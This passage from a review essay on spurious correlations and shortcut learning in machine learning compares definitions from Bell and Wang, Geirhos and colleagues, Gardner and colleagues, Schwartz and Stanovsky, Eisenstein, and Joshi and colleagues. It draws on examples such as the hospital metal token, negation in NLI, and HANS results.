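| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% | Patients may get the wrong diagnosis |
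| Human-likeness | a person would use | 53 | 18% | A doctor would not diagnose this way |
| Causality | reflect cause and effect | 12 | 4% | The token does not cause pneumonia |

The percentages are approximate because Bell and Wang probably screened some papers more leniently than others, a problem they do not discuss. They kept 25 per cent of the papers in the first random sample but 43 per cent of the remainder, and chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large. Stricter screening of the remainder might have given different percentages, but the figure for causality is so far below the others that it would probably still be the lowest.

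All the reasons lead to the same verdict on the metal token, but they diverge when the case changes slightly. If the two hospitals used the model only on their own patients, and their pneumonia rates stayed the same, the token would keep working, so it would pass on generalisability but still fail on relevance. The chest tube would pass on generalisability but fail on harm, because untreated patients do not have one. A faint sign of disease that no radiologist can see would fail only on human-likeness.

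Shortcuts can also be defined in terms of causality. Bell and Wang point out that the range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call their correlation spurious, but anyone could use one to predict the other for centuries.

Under the heading of generalisability, Bell and Wang quote the 2020 paper's statement that shortcuts fail to transfer to harder conditions. Under human-likeness, they quote its passage on the elephant-skinned cat, where Geirhos and colleagues say that a rule based on texture alone misses what object recognition means in human vision. This second quotation is fair but omits their point, in the same passage, that agreement with people is not always the aim, and that in medicine the aim may be to do better than people. Geirhos and colleagues also use the two criteria differently,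 with human expectations usually determining what the intended solution is and the out-of-distribution test determining whether the model has learned it.

Each reason depends on something that researchers seldom specify. No rule holds in every possible distribution, so requiring a rule to generalise means little until researchers say which distributions matter. For photographs, these could be pictures from another city or another continent. Requiring a rule to be human-like assumes that people see alike, but psychologists have found substantial differences in visual perception between societies. Relevance can depend on the available labels. In an ImageNet photograph labelled "tench", a person holding up the fish counts as irrelevant only because the dataset has no category for anglers.

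Defining shortcuts by the harm they do raises the question of whether a model should reflect the world as it is. Most nurses are women, so an image generator that nearly always draws nurses as women has learned a stable fact, but people may still reasonably object. The harm is less clear in the CelebA blond-hair task, where about 95 per cent of the blond people in the dataset are women. Researchers call this link spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, but Bell and Wang doubt that a mistake about hair colour would do much harm.

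Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is less a property of data than a relation between the data and a researcher's expectations. Their conclusion extends the 2020 paper's concession about the intended solution to a whole field. The choice of acceptable cues need not be arbitrary, because once a hospital has decided where it will use a detector and which errors matter most, it can test whether the token is an acceptable cue.

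### Whether every telling word is spurious

Language researchers had already tried to do without such expectations. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a task meant to test language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Their ideal is a dataset in which each word xᵢ satisfies

p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels),

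so that no word gives away anything by itself. "Amazing" appears mostly in favourable film reviews, but a reviewer can also negate it or use it sarcastically. Somebody who only wants to sort reviews should let a model use the correlation. Somebody who wants to know whether the model understands reviews should remove it. Purpose therefore comes back in, through the choice of which tasks are meant to test understanding.

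Gardner and colleagues also model how such correlations arise. Suppose a writer who has come up with a negative review containing "amazing" discards it with probability r and starts again. Among the reviews with that word, the share of positive ones is then

1 / (2 − r),

which is 50 per cent when r is 0, 67 per cent when r is 0.5 and 100 per cent when r is 1. More data from the same writers would leave this share unchanged and only make it easier to detect. With two equally common labels, the test statistic for a word that occurs n times, a share p̂ of them with one label, is

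z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n).

If 55 per cent of a word's appearances have the same label, z is 1 if the word appears 100 times, which could easily be chance, and 10 if it appears 10,000 times, which is very unlikely to be chance.

By a three-label version of this test, a very large number of words in SNLI are artefacts, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "near". Models seem to learn these associations. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as the whole input to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. Its probability for the associated label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the strongest evidence of a link than for the 50 with the weakest. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect within a full sentence could differ.

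Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept the argument and extend it from single words to combinations of words. A training set of four reviews could label "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set meets the standard. But a model can memorise the four pairs, learn that "very good" is always positive, and then get "not very good" wrong. Pairs of words would therefore need balancing too, then triples, and so on. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the text no longer predicts the label, so the model has nothing to learn.

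Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that anyone should want to balance away every correlation. People rely on defaults when a text leaves something out, such as assuming that someone who receives a present is pleased. The default is sometimes wrong, but a reader without it would understand less. They agree that balancing can remove some harmful correlations, but good data can't be defined as balanced data.

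Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes whether a word predicts the label from whether changing the word would change the label, two properties that the single-word definition conflates. The paper's example is an artificial language in which every sentence consists of a food, a phrase such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective. If the reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, perhaps 80 per cent of the time. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" does not change the sentiment, so the label is counterfactually invariant to the word even though the word is informative. Eisenstein considers correlations of this kind the ones worth removing, because the next group of reviewers may prefer sushi.

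The opposite can also happen. Suppose that half the positive reviews say "was delicious" and half "wasn't disappointing", while half the negative ones say "was disappointing" and half "wasn't delicious". Neither the adjective nor the negation predicts the sentiment by itself, but changing either one reverses it. Both are uninformative by themselves only when the reviews are balanced in exactly this way. If reviewers use negation less than half the time, as they surely do, "delicious" predicts a positive review even if nobody is biased.

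Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task. Even counterfactual invariance treats "wasn't" and "delicious" alike, yet researchers have been much more suspicious of negation words than of adjectives, and neither of the two properties explains why.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, come closest to an explanation. They use two probabilities from the theory of causation:

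- **Probability of necessity (PN):** for an example that has the feature and the label, the probability that the label would change if something else that fits replaced the feature.
- **Probability of sufficiency (PS):** for an example that has neither, the probability that adding the feature would produce the label.

Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS, where PS is its probability of sufficiency. A director's name in a film review has a low PS and a low probability of necessity (PN), because changing it alters nothing. "Not" in an NLI hypothesis often has a high PN, since removing it can turn a contradiction into something else, but a low PS, since adding it to an arbitrary pair of sentences does not reliably create a contradiction. A good model should ignore the name but has to use "not" along with the rest of the sentence. Bell and Wang quote Joshi and colleagues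 as an example of the relevance view, but Joshi and colleagues' main point is that many of the best-known cues in language data are relevant and still cause errors.

Joshi and colleagues admit that context can modify almost anything, so on a strict reading every feature is somewhat spurious. The next table applies the competing definitions to three words.

| Definition | Director's name in a review | "Amazing" in a review | "Not" in NLI |
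|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues | Spurious if it predicts the label | Spurious | Spurious |
| Eisenstein's causal sense | Spurious | Not spurious | Not spurious |
| *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* | Spurious | Not spurious if relevant | Not spurious if relevant |
| Joshi and colleagues | Spurious and irrelevant | Spurious as far as context can override it | Spurious but necessary |
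| Geirhos and colleagues | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |

The distinction between irrelevant and necessary features has practical consequences, which Joshi and colleagues tested with RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI. Their irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks that they added mostly to neutral hypotheses, and their necessary feature was word overlap. They used a method that repeatedly removes a feature from a model's internal representation. Accuracy on the hardest group of examples had dropped sharply by the time the method had largely removed overlap, but removing the exclamation marks did little damage.

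This may also be why Mendelson and Belinkov found that debiasing often makes overlap easier to extract. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment, balancing the training data left the compression score for overlap almost unchanged (3.5 before, 3.6 after), while the score for the exclamation marks fell from 47.6 to 10.2. The other two debiasing methods provide less clear evidence, because both made overlap somewhat easier to extract, but one barely reduced the score for the exclamation marks and the other slightly raised it.

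Necessary features are also harder to test. To check whether a model ignores a director's name, researchers can change the name and see if the answer changes. To check whether it relies on overlap, they need pairs with the same overlap but a different label, which they can get only by changing something else. HANS does this with constructions such as the passive, which are rare in MultiNLI. RoBERTa-large scored 56.2 per cent on the non-entailed pairs in HANS and 93.6 per cent on non-entailed pairs with high overlap from MultiNLI itself. BERT-base scored 12.9 and 82.5 per cent. BERT's score on HANS again suggests the overlap rule, but RoBERTa's is close to chance, and unfamiliar grammar may explain as much of it as a shortcut does.
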